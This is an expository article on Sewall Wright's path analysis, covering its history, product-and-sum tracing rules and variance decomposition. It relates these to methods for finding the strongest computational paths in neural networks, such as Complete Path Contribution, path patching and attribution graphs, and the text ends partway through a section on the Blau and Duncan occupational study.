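# Path analysis and the strongest path: what a century of debate implies for tracing computation in neural networks

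## What path analysis computes

Path analysis is a statistical method for splitting the relation between two variables into parts, one for each chain of causes and effects that connects them. The American geneticist Sewall Wright developed it between 1918 and 1921 to study inheritance in animals, and its use later spread. *Path Analysis in Agricultural Research* (Bondari, 1990) notes its extensive use in agriculture and sociology. Path analysis is the oldest form of the structural equation model, a set of equations, one for each dependent variable, that researchers read as statements about causes. The analysis usually produces a list of paths of unequal size. Readers may be inclined to treat the largest path as the explanation, which raises the question of how far it explains the outcome.

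In a path diagram, an arrow represents the claim that the variable at its tail directly causes the variable at its head. The number on the arrow, its weight, gives the strength of the influence. A path is a chain of such arrows. *Path, Causality, and Network Analysis* (2022), an appendix to a quantitative genetics textbook, gives the example of how the weight of the seed a plant grew from may affect the number of seeds the plant later produces. The effect may be direct, through a single arrow, or indirect, through the plant's height, leaf area and number of leaves. The total effect is how much the number of seeds would change if someone changed the seed weight and let everything downstream respond. In a linear system, it equals the sum of the direct effect and all the indirect ones.

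Whether an effect counts as direct or indirect depends on which variables the diagram includes. If a botanist adds root depth as another intermediate variable, part of seed weight's direct effect may become indirect. Denis and Legerski (2006), in *Causal Modeling and the Origins of Path Analysis*, cite the statistician Kenneth Bollen's warning that including or excluding variables can change the estimates of direct, indirect and total effects.

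An artificial neural network is also a set of units joined by weighted arrows. Each unit computes a number from the numbers of the units feeding into it, and a path from an input to an output runs through the units much as a path in the plant runs through height and leaf area. Researchers who want to explain an output often look for the strongest path, or the few strongest. They have a large advantage over Wright because they can read a network's weights directly, while he had to infer his from correlations. They also face a difficulty, because his method assumes linearity and most networks are not linear.

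### Rabbits, guinea pigs and the general method

In 1917 the biologist Charles Davenport argued that human stature depends more on factors acting on separate parts of the body than on factors acting on the body as a whole. Wright first tried to measure the relative importance of such factors in *On the Nature of Size Factors* (1918). He took correlations between rabbit bone measurements that his teacher William Castle had published, and concluded instead that most of the difference between individuals came from factors that affect the whole body. Denis and Legerski point out that this paper has no diagram or path coefficients, and that Bollen regards it as roughly a modern factor analysis. Most histories, including Dong's *Wright's path analysis* (2024), still date the invention of path analysis to 1918.

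Wright introduced the path diagram in a 1920 paper on piebald guinea pigs. He wanted to know how much of the variation in their coat patterns came from heredity and how much from the environment. For each animal, he drew arrows to the coat pattern from heredity (H), the environment that litter mates share before birth (E), and a remainder (D), which he took to be largely irregularity in development. He had to find the weights of these arrows, *h*, *e* and *d*, none of which he could observe.

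He found them by writing down equations that the weights had to satisfy. If the three causes are independent, their squared weights must add up to one:

h² + e² + d² = 1

Litter mates resemble each other by three routes, one through each parent and one through their shared environment. Let *b* be the weight from a parent's genetic constitution to its germ cell and *a* the weight from the germ cell to the offspring. Each parental route then contributes h·a·b·b·a·h, and the environmental route contributes e·e. Wright took the values of *a* and *b* from Mendel's laws, and *Path, Causality, and Network Analysis* shows that their product is one half. Each parental route therefore contributes h²/4, and the correlation between litter mates is h²/2 + e². A parent and its offspring are connected only by heredity, so by the same reasoning their correlation is h²/2. Heredity (h²) is therefore twice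 the parent-offspring correlation, and the shared environment (e²) is the litter-mate correlation minus the parent-offspring correlation.

According to Dong's account of the paper, heredity determined 42.2 per cent of the variation in coat pattern in the randomly mated stock, and developmental irregularity determined 57.5 per cent. That leaves 0.3 per cent for the common environment. These shares imply correlations of 0.211 between parent and offspring and 0.214 between litter mates, so the environmental share depends on a difference of 0.003 between the two correlations. The largest arrow in the diagram starts from D, developmental irregularity, which nobody had measured and which Wright defined as what remained after the other two causes.

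Wright then stated the method in general form in *Correlation and Causation* (1921). He began from the limits of the correlation coefficient, which gives "merely the resultant of all connecting paths of influence". In mechanics, a resultant is the sum of several forces, and the sum alone does not determine how many forces there were or in which direction each acted. Wright proposed to measure the influence along each path separately by combining the correlations with what was already known about causes. Where the causes were uncertain, he added, the method could still be used to work out the logical consequences of a hypothesis about them. The statistician Henry Niles attacked the method in 1922, mainly disputing whether it was legitimate to assume causes at all. Wright kept developing it and restated it at length in *The Method of Path Coefficients* (1934).

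### From a linear equation to a sum over paths

The rule at the centre of the method follows from a few lines of algebra. Take an outcome Y with two causes, Z₁ and Z₂, and suppose that Y is a weighted sum of them plus a constant and a residual *e*, which collects everything else that affects Y:

Y = c + b₁Z₁ + b₂Z₂ + e

The weight b₁ is a path regression. It gives the change in Y, in Y's own units, for each unit of Z₁ while Z₂ stays fixed. The next step is to standardise: subtract from each variable its mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that every variable has mean zero and standard deviation one. With small letters for the standardised variables, and *u* for the standardised residual, the equation becomes

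y = p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + qu

Here p₁, the path coefficient, equals b₁ multiplied by the standard deviation of Z₁ and divided by the standard deviation of Y. If each centimetre of height gives a plant three more seeds, and the standard deviations are 4 cm for height and 20 for seed count, the path coefficient from height to seeds is 3 × 4 / 20 = 0.6. Unlike a correlation, a path coefficient has a direction and can be larger than one. Researchers argued for a long time about whether to compare paths by these standardised weights or by the original ones.

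The correlation between two standardised variables is simply the average of their product. So multiply both sides of the equation by z₁ and average over all cases. The average of z₁ times itself is one. The average of z₂ times z₁ is their correlation, r₁₂. The average of *u* times z₁ is zero, provided the residual is uncorrelated with the causes. What remains is

r(Y, Z₁) = p₁ + p₂r₁₂

The correlation between Z₁ and Y thus has one part for the arrow from Z₁ to Y and another for the detour through Z₂. The detour's part can often be broken down further, because r₁₂ can itself be traced to arrows in the diagram. If Z₁ and Z₂ are correlated only because an arrow of weight *k* runs from Z₁ to Z₂, then r₁₂ is *k* and the detour contributes k × p₂, the product along Z₁→Z₂→Y. If they are correlated only because a variable W causes both, with weights *m* and *n*, then r₁₂ is m × n and the detour contributes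 m × n × p₂, the product along Z₁←W→Z₂→Y. Repeating the substitution as far as the diagram allows gives the product-and-sum rule: the correlation between two variables equals the sum, over all the paths that connect them, of the products of the coefficients along each path.

The diagram leaves some correlations unexplained. Wright drew each of these as a two-headed arrow, with the correlation as its weight.

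The tracing rules determine which routes through the diagram count as connecting paths. A path may run backwards along arrows, from effect to cause, and then forwards, but never forwards and then backwards. Height and leaf area, for example, do not become correlated merely because both affect the number of seeds. A path may contain at most one two-headed arrow, because the number on that arrow is already the whole correlation between the two variables it joins, and chaining several would count the same association twice. A path may not pass through the same variable more than once. *Intro to path analysis*, a set of course notes from the University of Notre Dame, also gives the algebraic method and recommends it as less prone to mistakes, though less intuitive.

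The rules also separate a correlation from an effect. The total effect includes only paths that run forwards all the way from cause to outcome. Paths that first run backwards to a common cause add to the correlation but not to the effect.

Wright could use the equations in either direction, predicting correlations from known coefficients or trying to solve for the coefficients from known correlations. His 1931 paper *Statistical Methods in Biology* does both with Barbara Burks's data on the intelligence test scores of Californian children. For adopted children, he assumed that the foster parents' scores were related to the child's score only through the quality of the home. The home correlated 0.29 with the child's score and the foster parents' scores correlated 0.23 with it, so by the product rule the correlation between foster parents' scores and homes had to be 0.23 / 0.29 = 0.79. Burks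 had no figure for this correlation in the adoptive families, but in a comparable group of families raising their own children it was 0.86, which Wright thought close enough.

The diagram for that comparison group had five unknown coefficients but only four equations, three from the observed correlations and one from a further condition. Wright thought that these data alone allowed no numerical interpretation, and that making this plain was a merit of the method. He got a fifth equation by assuming that the home affected children in the same way in both groups, so he could use the effect found for the adopted children.

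### Shares of variance

The guinea pig percentages are shares of variance, and they come from a companion rule. Multiply the standardised equation for *y* by itself and average. The left side is one, and the result is the equation of complete determination:

1 = p₁² + p₂² + 2p₁p₂r₁₂ + q²

Wright called the square of the path coefficient from a cause to an effect the degree of determination by that cause. When the causes are independent, r₁₂ is zero, so the squares add up to one and each can be read as a percentage. He assumed this for H, E and D. When the causes are correlated, there is also a joint term, which belongs to neither cause alone and can be negative.

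The textbook appendix shows how much this matters, using the growth of 100 feral pigeons. A pigeon's weight on day 26 is exactly its weight on day 2 plus its gains over four periods of six days, so there is no residual. The squared coefficients of these five parts are 0.014, 0.255, 0.437, 0.584 and 0.385, which add up to 1.675. The joint terms total −0.675 and bring the sum back to one. They are negative largely because birds that gained a lot in one period tended to gain less in another. Growth between days 14 and 20 has the largest squared coefficient, 0.584, but this doesn't mean that it accounts for 58 per cent of the variation in final weight, because the five such percentages would total 167.

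Path analysis produces two breakdowns. The first divides the variance of an outcome among its immediate causes, using squared path coefficients and joint terms. The second divides a correlation or an effect among paths, using the signed product of the coefficients along each path. "The strongest path" refers to the second breakdown. An arrow into the outcome can have a large squared coefficient without being on the strongest path from a given starting point.

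### What has to hold

Each step of the derivation used an assumption. Multiplying coefficients along a path requires linearity, which means that a one-unit change in a cause has the same effect at every value of that cause. Adding the paths together requires additivity, which means that the effect of one cause does not depend on the value of another. The terms with *u* dropped out only because the residual was uncorrelated with the causes. If something outside the diagram affects both Z₁ and Y, p₁ will include its influence. The residuals of different variables must also be independent of one another; otherwise the diagram needs a two-headed arrow between them, which contributes to the sum. Dong adds that Wright's systems contain no feedback, so no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself.

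The diagram has to come from outside the analysis. It determines which equations exist, and a different diagram of the same variables gives different coefficients. Dong illustrates this with the guinea pigs. If the arrow between developmental irregularity and coat pattern were reversed, only heredity and environment would be causes of the pattern, the condition would become h² + e² = 1, and the weights could change, though the correlations would stay the same. *Path, Causality, and Network Analysis* similarly presents three diagrams for its plant, all compatible with the same covariances, and warns that they can lead to rather different biological interpretations.

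### A system with three paths

In a small invented system, a variable X affects an outcome Y in three ways: through an intermediate variable A, through another intermediate variable B, and directly. All variables are standardised, the residuals are independent, and nothing else connects X with Y.

| Path | Weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| X→A→Y | 0.9 × 0.8 | +0.72 |
| X→B→Y | 0.6 × (−0.9) | −0.54 |
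| X→Y | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| Total | | +0.28 |

The direct effect of X on Y is 0.10 and the indirect effects sum to 0.18. The total effect is 0.28, and since no path from X runs backwards to a common cause, the correlation between X and Y is also 0.28. The weights are possible ones: by the equation of complete determination, X, A and B together account for 71.8 per cent of the variance of Y and the residual for the other 28.2 per cent. (That these look like two of the figures in the table is a coincidence.)

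The correlation between A and Y differs from A's effect on Y. A affects Y with a weight of 0.8, but it is also connected with Y backwards through X. The path A←X→B→Y contributes 0.9 × 0.6 × (−0.9) = −0.486, and A←X→Y contributes 0.09. The correlation is therefore 0.404, about half the effect. B has a larger coefficient into Y than A does, 0.9 against 0.8 in absolute size. Correct arithmetic therefore puts B first when ranking the immediate causes of Y by their squared coefficients, but puts the path through A first when ranking the paths from X.

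A researcher who has measured only X and Y sees only the total effect, 0.28. A single weak path would give the same figure, as would countless other combinations of paths, which is what Wright meant by a resultant. Someone who has found only the strongest path and takes it for the whole effect of X would expect Y to rise by 0.72 standard deviations for each standard deviation of X. This is more than two and a half times the true figure, because it leaves out the path through B, which has the opposite sign. The 0.72 does correctly measure how much the effect of X on Y falls if an experimenter holds A constant. The effect drops from 0.28 to −0.44, so raising X then lowers Y.

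## How the strongest paths in a neural network are found

The units of a neural network form layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation. One common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The gradient of the output with respect to a unit is how fast the output changes when that unit's activation shifts slightly. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training networks, computes the gradients for all units in one pass from the output back to the input.

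Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this stream and adds its result to it. Attention heads carry information from one token's stream to another's, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of ordinary units, process each token separately. The output is a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers prefer to work with features, which are patterns of activation that tend to correspond to one recognisable concept, such as a particular city.

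A path through a layered network passes through one unit in each layer, so the number of paths is the product of the layer widths. A network that takes a 784-pixel image and has three hidden layers of 128 units has 784 × 128 × 128 × 128, or about 1.6 billion, paths to each output, though they share only about 133,000 weights. With twelve hidden layers, the number of paths is about 1.5 × 10²⁸. Wright could write out every path in his diagrams by hand, but anyone who wants the strongest path in a network has to either find it without checking most of the others or make the diagram smaller first.

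### Multiplying along paths

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, wrote a transformer as a sum over paths. They worked with small models that had attention heads but no MLPs, and they held fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. Each layer is then linear: it passes the residual stream on unchanged and adds the output of its heads. If H₁ and H₂ stand for the combined effect of the heads in the first and second layers, the two layers together multiply their input by

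(1 + H₂)(1 + H₁) = 1 + H₁ + H₂ + H₂H₁

The terms of the expansion are the direct path, the paths through one head in either layer, and the paths through one head in each layer. With twelve heads per layer, this makes 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 paths. The expansion requires only the model's weights and, for a given text, its attention patterns. Each path has a signed effect on every logit, so a researcher can rank the paths after choosing a measure of their size.

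Networks with MLPs are not linear, so an arrow has no single number that holds for all inputs. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) used gradients instead. The chain rule expresses the effect of a small change in an input as a sum over paths, where each path contributes the product of the local derivatives along it. A local derivative is the rate at which one unit responds to the unit just before it on the path.

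Their model was an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. They set out to explain the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the incorrect one. They paired each sentence with a comparison sentence in which the subject's word vector lay halfway between its singular and plural forms. They averaged each path's product over points between the two sentences and ranked the paths by that average, keeping its sign. To limit the number of paths, they treated each gate, a group of 650 units, as a single node. This left 16 paths when the verb directly followed the subject and 41,561 in their longest sentences, few enough to compute every one.

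### Complete Path Contribution

In November 2026 Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, developed this quantity into a general method for feedforward networks. They start from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and move in a straight line to the actual input x. A number α tracks the progress from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For a path from input i through the units h₁, h₂ and so on up to h_L and then the output y, the contribution is

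C = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂h₁/∂xᵢ)(∂h₂/∂h₁) … (∂y/∂h_L) dα

A path's strength is the product of the local derivatives along it, averaged as the input moves from the baseline to its actual value, then multiplied by the change in the input. In practice, a program evaluates the product at a limited number of points and adds up the results. Liu and colleagues use 64 points in their main example.

The contributions of all paths sum to the change in the output, a property known as completeness. This follows from the chain rule. The total change in y is the integral of its rate of change, dy/dα, along the line, and at every point dy/dα is a sum over all paths. Each path's term in that sum is the product of its local derivatives times xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the rate at which its input changes. The integral of each term is that path's contribution C, and since the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, the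 contributions add up to the total change.

Suppose an input x rises from 0 to 3 and affects y through a unit h = ReLU(x − 1), which feeds y with weight 2, and through a direct arrow of weight −1. The unit stays at zero until x reaches 1, so the derivative along the first path is 0 for a third of the way and 2 for the rest. This path contributes 3 × 2 × 2/3 = 4, the direct path contributes −3, and their sum, 1, is the actual change in y. Someone who used only the gradient at the end point would credit the first path with 3 × 2 = 6 and get a total of 3.

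In a linear network the local derivatives are simply the weights, and they're the same at every point on the line. The integral then drops out:

C = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × w₁ × w₂ × …

This is Wright's product rule in unstandardised form, with path regressions as the weights. If the input changes by one standard deviation, dividing C by the output's standard deviation gives his standardised product, because the standard deviations of the intermediate variables cancel. Only his forward paths have a counterpart here, because C divides up an effect, not a correlation.

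Lu and colleagues had already required the influences of all paths to sum to the influence of the input. Liu and colleagues describe their own definition as mathematically equivalent, and extend the sum to units and layers. The contributions of all the paths through a unit add up to that unit's contribution, and the contributions of all the units in a layer add up to the output change, so paths, units and layers are measured on the same scale.

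### Searching without listing every path

Finding the strongest path is fairly easy if there is only one input and no averaging. At each unit, ordinary backpropagation adds up the products along all the paths from that unit to the output. A program that instead keeps only the largest absolute product at each unit finds the strongest path in a single pass. Kevin Du and colleagues generalised backpropagation in a 2023 paper and, according to Liu and colleagues, could find the single top path exactly. They used a path's raw gradient as its value, with no baseline.

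This shortcut no longer works when we average over points between baseline and input. When two partial paths meet at a unit, the one that is weaker so far may end up stronger, because the later derivatives may be large at the points where it is strong. Lu and colleagues faced this problem in a 2021 follow-up on the language model BERT and, according to Liu and colleagues, used a beam search, which keeps only a few promising candidates at each layer. Liu and colleagues tested such searches in a network with three hidden layers. To recover all the paths requested, a beam search through the strongest individual weights had to list about 100 times as many paths. A search through the strongest units had to list about 10,000 times as many, which shows that the strongest path need not be a chain of the strongest units.

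The search builds paths from the input one unit at a time. Before it starts, a backward pass computes, for each unit and each point on the line, the largest absolute product that any continuation to the output could have. At each point, the program multiplies this value by the absolute product along the partial path so far, then sums the results over all points. The sum is an upper bound on the absolute contribution of every full path that begins with that partial path. The program keeps partial paths in a queue ordered by this bound and always extends the one at the top. Finished paths join the same queue, ranked by the absolute size of their exact contribution. When a finished path reaches the top, no remaining path can be stronger, so the program returns it as the next strongest.

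For example, suppose the queue holds two partial paths with ceilings of 5 and 3. Extending the first produces finished paths of size 4 and 1. The path of size 4 is now at the top of the queue and must be the strongest, since no path along the second route can exceed 3. The program never evaluates the paths along the second route, of which there may be thousands.

The program ranks paths by the absolute size of their contributions but keeps each contribution's sign. To rank paths over many images, it averages each path's signed contributions and then takes the absolute size of the average. A path that strongly raises the output on some images and strongly lowers it on others can therefore rank near the bottom.

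In a 12-layer network trained to recognise handwritten digits, the search found the 100,000 strongest of 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths in 11 minutes on a laptop. Its memory use peaked at 80 gigabytes, more than the laptop's 36. In a smaller run, a modified queue reduced the number of stored entries from 3.7 million to about 200,000, but it made the search between 1.8 and 12 times slower. The search has no guaranteed worst-case running time. Liu and colleagues estimate that a table of the local derivatives for one pair of layers in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, would take 2.5 terabytes, so the exact search is not yet practical for language models at the level of single neurons. For a larger image model, they computed contributions for pairs of attention heads instead.

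### Changing the input to one path

Path patching measures a path's effect by experiment. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues presented the method in 2023, and Liu and colleagues describe the procedure. The researcher chooses an original input, a comparison input, and a path or set of paths to test. After running the network on both inputs and storing the activations, the researcher runs it again on the original input, but gives the first arrow of the path its value from the comparison input. Each unit along the path passes its altered value only to the next unit on the path, while all other arrows carry their original values. The change in the output is the effect of the path.

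In the invented system of X, A, B and Y, the original input is X = 1 and the comparison is X = 0. Patching X→A→Y feeds 0 to A and lowers Y by 0.72, which is the path's contribution. Patching and Complete Path Contribution always give the same result in linear networks. In nonlinear networks, the effect of patching a path can depend on which other paths the researcher patches at the same time.

Patching gives a signed result by running the network, without using gradients. But it measures only the paths someone has thought to test. Ranking paths requires a separate run for each candidate, so patching is better suited to checking a short list than to finding the candidates.

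### Attribution graphs

For large language models, researchers now mostly look for paths in a simplified version of the network. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They first trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any time. They then put the transcoder in place of the MLPs to make a replacement model. For a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts.

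This is too inaccurate for studying a particular answer, so they make a special version for each prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back in as separate terms, which makes the outputs match the original model's exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation (a step that rescales the residual stream) at their values on that prompt, so that the links between features become linear. An edge from one feature to another is the activation of the first multiplied by a weight. The total input to each feature, before its threshold, is the sum of the edges that lead into it. Each weight is a sum over all the routes from one feature to the other through attention heads and the residual stream, so a single edge combines many of the paths that Elhage and colleagues would have listed separately.

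The resulting attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To decide which parts matter, Ameisen and colleagues replace each edge with its absolute value and rescale the edges into every node so that they sum to 1. If A is the table of rescaled edges, then A² contains the strengths of all paths of two steps, A³ those of three steps, and so on. The sum A + A² + A³ + … gives the total influence of each node on each other node over paths of every length, and a single matrix inversion computes it:

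(I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix. They rank nodes by their influence on the output logits and prune the least influential.

This ranking ignores the signs of the graph's edges. In the X, A, B and Y system with X = 1, the edges into Y are +0.72 from A, −0.54 from B and +0.10 from X itself. Taking their absolute values and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.53, 0.40 and 0.07. The path through B therefore has 40 per cent of the influence, with no indication that it lowers Y. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative. That would remove the path through B from the ranking and leave shares of 0.88 for A and 0.12 for X. The method also scores nodes and edges rather than whole paths, so researchers pick out paths by following edges through the pruned graph on a screen.

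Freezing the attention patterns also has a drawback. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, a text that mentioned "Aunt Sally" and ended with the word "Aunt". The graph traced the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but didn't show why the model attended to that word, which was the interesting part of the computation.

Several groups extended the method in 2026. Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that it may be unnecessary, because circuits (the parts of a network that matter for some behaviour) made of ordinary MLP neurons performed as well as circuits made of learned features at the same sparsity. The behaviour in that comparison was subject-verb agreement, according to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026).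 Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, built an automatic pipeline on this kind of tracing. For a given prompt, they treat each nonlinearity as a constant multiplier and block gradients through the computation of the attention patterns. A neuron's score is its activation times the gradient of the sum of the five highest logits, and they drop neurons that score below 0.5 per cent of that sum. The scores are signed, and the pipeline is designed to put neurons with opposite effects on the output in different groups.

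*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces features in the image generator FLUX.1. It starts with one target feature and computes the edges into it. It then repeatedly extends the graph from the features whose edges are largest in absolute size, giving more weight to edges that lead strongly to the target. A graph takes up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on one high-end processor. The edges keep their signs, but the signs don't affect which features are expanded next.

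### From a path to an explanation

Lu and colleagues used their ranking of paths to explain how a model makes the verb agree with its subject in sentences like "The boys behind the tree run", where "tree" is closer to the verb than "boys". In every type of sentence they tried, the path with the largest positive contribution went from the subject through the first layer into the memory of the second layer, and stayed there until the verb. They took this to mean that the model stores a "number bit" for the subject that the words in between can't change. The strongest path from the intervening noun followed the same route, but its contribution was negative when that noun differed in number from the subject. They explained agreement errors as cases in which this negative contribution outweighs the positive one from the subject.

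They had several reasons to trust this account. Two of the 650 neurons stood out within the path, the same two that Lakretz and colleagues had found in 2019 by switching neurons off. With everything except the subject's main path held at its average value, the model still chose the correct verb form in 70 per cent of sentences with a prepositional phrase, compared with 87 per cent for the intact model. Accuracy fell to 51 per cent, about chance, when only that path was held at its average. Removing the intervening noun's path instead raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

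These tests show that the path is necessary for the model's performance on this task. They give weaker evidence that it is sufficient, since 70 per cent is only about halfway between chance and the intact model's score. Lu and colleagues called the other paths insignificant in comparison, even though the main path accounted for only 5 to 10 per cent of the positive contributions in these sentences.

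Attribution graphs require more interpretation, because someone has to name the features. Ameisen and colleagues label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes, then group features with similar roles. For the prompt "36+59=", they describe three main paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One computes the last digit from 6 and 9, and the other two estimate the size of the sum with different precision. The paths then join to produce 95.

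To test this, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of chosen groups of features and checked whether the effects followed the arrows. Reversing a last-digit group weakened the rest of the last-digit path and left the size estimates mostly intact. When they reversed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. But when they reversed the features for the 9, it answered 91 rather than the 92 that would follow from the same logic. They warn against reading much into such numbers, but point out that Nikankin and colleagues had found a similar mixture of rules of thumb by studying neurons.

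Ameisen and colleagues argue more generally that influence in the graph predicts what happens in the original model. Across pairs of features, the influence score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature on the later one. It also predicted effects on the output better than a feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did, which is evidence that the longer paths carry real information. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the replacement model and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how much of the output their simplified diagrams account for, because they had deliberately left out features that were necessary but uninteresting.

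The best-known example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the model first retrieves Texas and then its capital, Austin. Neuron-level tracing in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave a similar result. Arora and colleagues then automated the labelling by having one language model describe each group of neurons and another predict the group's scores from that description alone. Predictions of which input words drove a group were about as accurate with the automatic descriptions as with human labels (a mean correlation of 0.77 against 0.78), and predictions of the group's effects on the output were more accurate (0.81 against 0.65).

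Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested whether such labels have any causal meaning. They labelled features in the model Gemma-2-2B by their responses to a few related prompts. They then weakened the features for one city, state and capital and strengthened those for another. The model switched to the new capital in 72.8 per cent of 2,450 pairs. When they chose features only by influence in the graph, keeping the total influence the same as for the labelled features, it switched in 4.2 per cent. The labels evidently carried information that the ranking lacked. But a pair counted as a success if any combination of the three groups worked, including the features for the capital alone, so the result supports the labels more than it supports the chain from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

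## Where the diagram comes from

Path analysis starts with a diagram the analyst has already drawn, and the first dispute about the method was whether anyone can justify drawing one.

### The exchange of 1922 and 1923

Henry Niles, of Johns Hopkins University, published his attack on path analysis in the journal *Genetics*. He found no fault with Wright's algebra, but he denied that a researcher could set up in advance "a comparatively simple graphic system" that truly shows how several variables act on one another.

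Dong traces part of this to the philosophy of Karl Pearson, then the dominant figure in statistics. Pearson regarded causation as perfect correlation, a limiting case that never occurs in nature. Niles argued that causation could be more than correlation only if causes made their effects necessary, and that nobody had ever proved such necessity. He also raised a problem for people who do believe in causes, which is that every cause in a diagram has causes of its own, and so do those. Anyone who tried to include all the important ones would end up covering the whole universe and still find "no logical stopping place".

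Niles also produced counterexamples in which Wright's rules seemed to give impossible coefficients. But Dong points out that Niles had left the arrowheads off his diagrams, and nobody can apply the tracing rules without them.

Wright replied in 1923 that he had never made the "preposterous claim" that path coefficients provide a general formula for deducing causes (quoted in Denis and Legerski). The method combined correlations with causal knowledge that the researcher already had. He found that, despite the endless chain of causes, one could in practice isolate part of the universe and study causation within it. Niles answered that the mathematics seemed sound if one granted the assumptions, but that he did not grant them, and Wright did not continue the exchange.

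Dong thinks the endless chain was a real problem and that Wright had no rigorous answer to it. A later generation found one. An analyst can leave out a system's earlier causes if the variables with no arrows leading into them are statistically independent of one another. Given the values of these variables, their own causes add nothing to explaining the rest. This replaces Niles's worry about the universe with a condition that may or may not hold in a given case, though it doesn't prove that any particular diagram is right.

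### One set of data, two diagrams

Burks's data on adopted and own children show how much depends on the diagram. Her 1928 study covered about 200 children adopted at an average age of three months and about 100 children living with their own parents. She also graded each home as an environment for a child. Wright's 1931 reanalysis uses the average of the two parents' scores.

| Correlation | Adopted children | Own children |
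|---|---|---|
| Child's score and parents' score | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Child's score and home | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Parents' score and home | not calculated | 0.86 |

The routine analysis treats the child's score as a weighted sum of the parents' score and the quality of the home. If C is the child's score, P the parents' score and E the home, the standardised weight of the home is

[r(C,E) − r(C,P) × r(E,P)] / [1 − r(E,P)²]

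With a correlation of 0.86 between parents and home in both groups, this gives +0.35 for the adopted children and −0.13 for the own children. If these numbers were effects, a better home would help adopted children and slightly harm children who live with their own parents. Wright thought nobody had the right to read them this way. The equations were the best available for predicting a child's score, but they did not describe what produced it.

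His own diagram has no arrow from the parents' score to the child's. It has one arrow from the home, with weight *e*, and one from the child's heredity (H), with weight *h*. The parents' score is only correlated with these two causes. Heredity and home may also be correlated with each other, because good heredity in earlier generations may have helped to build good homes. Among the adopted children, however, heredity should be unrelated to the foster parents and their home, since Burks had found no sign that agencies matched children to families by intelligence. For this group the equations are

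r(C,E) = e = 0.29

r(C,P) = e × r(E,P) = 0.23

e² + h² = 1

The first two give the familiar 0.79 for the correlation between parents and home, and the third gives 0.96 for *h*. For the own children, the equations are

r(E,P) = 0.86

r(C,E) = e + h × r(H,E) = 0.49

r(C,P) = e × r(E,P) + h × r(H,P) = 0.61

e² + h² + 2eh × r(H,E) = 1

The five unknowns are *e*, *h* and the three correlations among home, heredity and parents. Four equations are not enough to determine them, so Wright needed the adopted children, because adoption had broken the link between their heredity and their homes. He assumed that the ratio of *e* to *h* was the same in both groups. He did not reuse the weight of 0.29 itself, because a standardised weight depends on how much the scores vary, and they vary more where good heredity and good homes go together.

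With this fifth equation, *e* is about 0.27 and *h* about 0.90. The home now has nearly the same positive weight in both groups, which removes the contradiction. The solution also explains the negative regression weight. In it, the correlation between the parents' score and the child's heredity is only 0.42, so holding the parents' score constant is a poor way to hold heredity constant. The equations imply that, among own children whose parents have equal scores, better homes go with less favourable heredity. The regression weight adds the contribution of this association (−0.405) to the effect of the home (0.272), giving −0.133.

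Wright took the result as proof that the contradiction had been an illusion. The fit alone would be weak proof, because five equations in five unknowns usually have a solution, but the rough match between 0.79 and 0.86 was an independent check.

The diagram also labels everything except the measured home environment as heredity. Wright conceded that the data could not separate heredity from unmeasured environment, and he could only "surmise" that heredity made up most of the two combined.

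He then extended the diagram back a generation, which gave it twelve paths, but he could find only nine equations. He could not get the rest by assuming that the parents had grown up under the same conditions as their children, because this turned out to be mathematically impossible. He used weaker assumptions and one small arbitrary value instead, and rounded the coefficients to the nearest 0.05.

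### Fathers, sons and schools

Path analysis entered sociology in the 1960s, where no equivalent of Mendel's laws was available. In *The American Occupational Structure* (1967), Peter Blau and Otis Dudley Duncan asked how far a man's origins determine his occupation. They used a 1962 survey of some 20,000 American men. *Linear Statistical Models for Causation*, a critical review of such models, reproduces their diagram and correlations. Arrows run from the father's education and occupation to the son's education, and from there to his first job and his occupation in 1962. Multiplying the coefficients gives four forward paths from the father's occupation to the son's:

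| Path from father's occupation to son's occupation | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Direct | 0.115 |
| Through son's education | 0.110 |
| Through son's first job | 0.063 |
| Through son's education, then first job | 0.034 |
| Total effect | 0.322 |

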